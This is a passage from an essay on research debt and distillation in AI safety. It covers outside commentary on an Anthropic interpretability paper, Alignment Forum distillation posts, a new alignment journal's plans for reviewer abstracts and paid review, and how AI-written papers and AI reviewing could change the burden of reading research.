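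The team invited outside experts to comment and published their responses, as Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* records. Two of these experts, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, had helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) wrote that they had exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June, while the report was still changing, partly because of these exchanges. They set the passages on later findings in a different typeface to show what had come after their first draft.

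This is close to the informal review that Distill's editors had recommended. The reviewers signed their work, put in far more effort than most referees do, and improved the paper before it appeared. But Anthropic chose them, and nobody outside the company could have stopped publication. Two scientists whose theory the paper extends are the people best qualified to judge it, but they are also among those with the most to gain if it is right.

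### Distillation among safety researchers

Safety researchers applied "Research Debt" to their own field. In August 2020, nearly a year before the journal's hiatus, Raemon created a topic page on the Alignment Forum called *Distillation & Pedagogy*, which quotes the essay's four forms of debt almost in full. Raemon argued that a field needs both to discover new ideas and to make existing ones easier for newcomers to learn. In 2022 the forum member johnswentworth published "Call For Distillers", which is first in the topic page's list of posts.

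By 2025 the page listed 30 posts. Many of them explain somebody else's research programme. Adam Shimi wrote a guide to infra-Bayesianism, a difficult mathematical theory that Vanessa Kosoy originated with Alexander Appel. The theory describes how an agent should reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis it can represent. Segerie, who later wrote the critique of interpretability, explained a plan for AI safety by the researcher known as Davidad. Others are annotated reading lists, such as Nanda's guide to his favourite interpretability papers. Two of the most substantial posts, on "natural abstractions" and "shard theory", are titled as critiques as well as explanations. This gives some support to Olah and Carter's view that distillation is research, because a person who restates an argument clearly enough to teach it is likely to find its gaps.

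The list shows that people did the work, but not whether it helped newcomers learn faster or led to better research. What counts as a distillation also depends on the reader, and an explanation that clears the debt for insiders may leave most of it in place for everyone else. One newcomer, following the advice to write distillations, summarised the first part of "Risks From Learned Optimization", a well-known series by Hubinger and others. An experienced member of the forum replied that the series was itself one of the most valuable distillations in the field, since it organised ideas that many alignment researchers were already using. The newcomer had found every sentence hard to read, and the series became easier only months later.

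These posts connect distillation with safety more simply than Distill did. If safety research is useful, then helping safety researchers understand one another is useful too, whether or not explaining neural networks changes the habits of machine learning researchers. But safety is a small field, and according to the research debt argument, a small field gains less from careful explanation than a large one because each explanation has fewer readers.

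### A new journal for alignment

Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Journal*, set out to do for AI alignment some of what Distill had tried to do for machine learning. They observed that alignment research is scattered. Ordinary journals are slow and unfamiliar with the subject, machine learning conferences favour short-term gains in capabilities, and online forums examine a few popular posts closely but give most others little expert attention. The group wanted a journal with the prestige of a conference, the speed of a website and the thoroughness of an established journal.

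Two of their plans concern the effort of reading papers. For each accepted paper, a reviewer will write a "reviewer abstract" of one to three paragraphs, to appear beside the authors' abstract. It will explain what the paper contributes, where it is weak and who would benefit from reading it. A reviewer has already extracted a short summary from the paper, but normally only the decision to accept or reject is kept.

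The group tried the idea at a 2025 conference called ODYSSEY. One reviewer told readers that a paper on random neural networks was a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known results. Another warned that a paper on decision theory was dense, relied on strong assumptions, and would disappoint anyone hoping for surprising theorems. Few authors would describe their own papers this way. The organisers had feared arguments between authors and reviewers over the wording, but there were very few.

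Riedel and colleagues also plan to pay reviewers, probably between $500 and $2,000. In the scheme they gave as a starting point, a reviewer of a paper with *p* pages who finishes *w* weeks before a four-week deadline earns

q(100 + 20p) + 100w

dollars, where *q* is 1 for a standard review and 2 for an excellent one. Writing the reviewer abstract earns another $300. For a 20-page paper, a standard review delivered a week early brings $600, and an excellent one delivered two weeks early, with the abstract, brings $1,500. They considered an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable, since they put the cost of producing a typical American research paper at $50,000 to $200,000. They recognised that the scheme may go wrong, for instance if reviewers come to think that editors pay more for favourable reports, and were prepared to abandon it.

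They seem to have learned from Distill mainly to attempt less. They wrote that Distill's "post-mortem is well taken" and promised to discuss it in a later post. They do not plan to support interactive content, because they think it would take a lot of effort for a modest benefit. They also did not promise to mentor authors, so their editors should avoid the conflict between helping authors and judging their work. But they will pay reviewers and not editors, and the editors who burned out at Distill were also unpaid. They acknowledge this constraint and gave it as one reason for asking a reviewer to write the extra abstract.

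They have also returned to a premise that Distill's editors gave up, that a journal's standing can win respect for work that institutions now overlook. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Distill was asking universities to accept interactive explanations as research. Most of the work the new journal is meant to publish, such as theorems and formal arguments, already looks like research to a conservative department but lacks a recognised place to appear.

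*The Alignment Journal* (2026), which announces the journal's staff and scope, says the journal aims to help solve the problem of designing a superintelligent AI that is aligned with human values. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is paying for the first year, whereas Distill's donors had funded a prize while volunteers ran the journal itself. The seven advisers include Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote Distill's one article about safety. Kosoy, whose theory had needed a distiller, is one of the eight senior editors.

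The editors will accept "insightful translational and synthesis work" that is not strictly novel, provided it is correct, deepens understanding, and would be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read at that moment. They will decline surveys that do not synthesise deeply.

Their rules on interpretability would have excluded much of what Distill published. They want claims that would still matter if any particular model disappeared, and will normally reject, without review, a paper that reports findings about a model's internals but makes no formal claim about what such findings can establish. Most of the Circuits articles described the neurons of a single image network, and "Zoom In" had defended such descriptive work. For now the editors are also unlikely to review studies of how people interact with AI, which might have excluded Irving's own article with Askell.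 A safety journal can therefore have a clearer purpose than Distill had, but accept less of the kind of research that most often connects Distill with safety.

As of September 2026, the journal was accepting papers by invitation, and its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It is therefore too early to say whether reviewer abstracts save readers time or whether universities will respect the journal.

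### Research that AI writes

Oderinwale warned in an April 2025 essay that explanation was not keeping pace with the production of research, and that research debt "risks becoming unmanageable". The warning was about research in general, but it applies more strongly if AI can write papers. Mirror, a new online journal of interpretability, already publishes only studies of language models that are designed, carried out and written up by language models.

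The earlier model of a field makes the danger easy to see. If each of the N researchers writes *k* papers instead of one, each person's total is

k(a + b(N − 1))

hours, where *a* is the time to write a paper and *b* the time to read one. For the hasty writers in the earlier field of 100, with one paper each, the total was 208 hours. Suppose that AI cuts the writing to 2 hours per paper and people respond by producing five papers each. The total rises to 1,000 hours, nearly all of it reading. To get back to 208, AI would also have to cut the time needed to understand a paper from 2 hours to 24 minutes. These numbers are invented, and in practice people would read a smaller share of what appears and spend more time choosing, which is the form of debt that Olah and Carter called noise.

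The founders of the alignment journal expect some poor AI-written papers. They do not think these will overwhelm them at the start, but accept that the problem may grow with the journal. In a discussion of their plans, Riedel said the editors expect to reject low-quality submissions by hand for now, whether or not AI wrote them, so that reviewers don't have to deal with them. He left open how soon the editors would need automated tools to avoid being overburdened. While screening is done by hand, the extra work created by bulk writing falls on the few people who screen it, much as the work of producing good explanations fell on Distill's editors.

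Riedel and colleagues also expect AI to do part of the reading. They intend to let authors and reviewers use language models freely, and may give reviewers a report from a specialised service, which costs $30 to $50 per paper and takes about half an hour. Reviewers would see this report only after submitting their own, so that it does not influence them. The group is also testing language models for finding suitable reviewers and calls the results promising.

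Some evidence suggests that such help is useful. The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, had a language model review all 22,977 papers that reached full review, at a cost of less than a dollar each. In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures of quality, with one of the widest gaps in finding technical errors. Only about 14% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation. The AI reviews also tended to be wordy and to focus on minor points, and they were weak at judging novelty and significance. Significance is what a person most needs judged when deciding which of a hundred papers to read.

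Explaining a paper is also a different task from checking it. If AI can explain any paper at the level of the person asking, it could lower *b* for everyone without the 50 hours of expert help that Distill's articles needed. That would remove the limit the hiatus essay described. The survey didn't test this, since it covered reviews and not what readers had understood.

AI-written research also differs from the typical case in "Research Debt", where a confused reader could in principle ask the author. When a language model has done the study and written it up, there may be no person to ask. The first human reader then has to work out whether the result is true and why, and another language model's explanation helps only as far as someone can check it.
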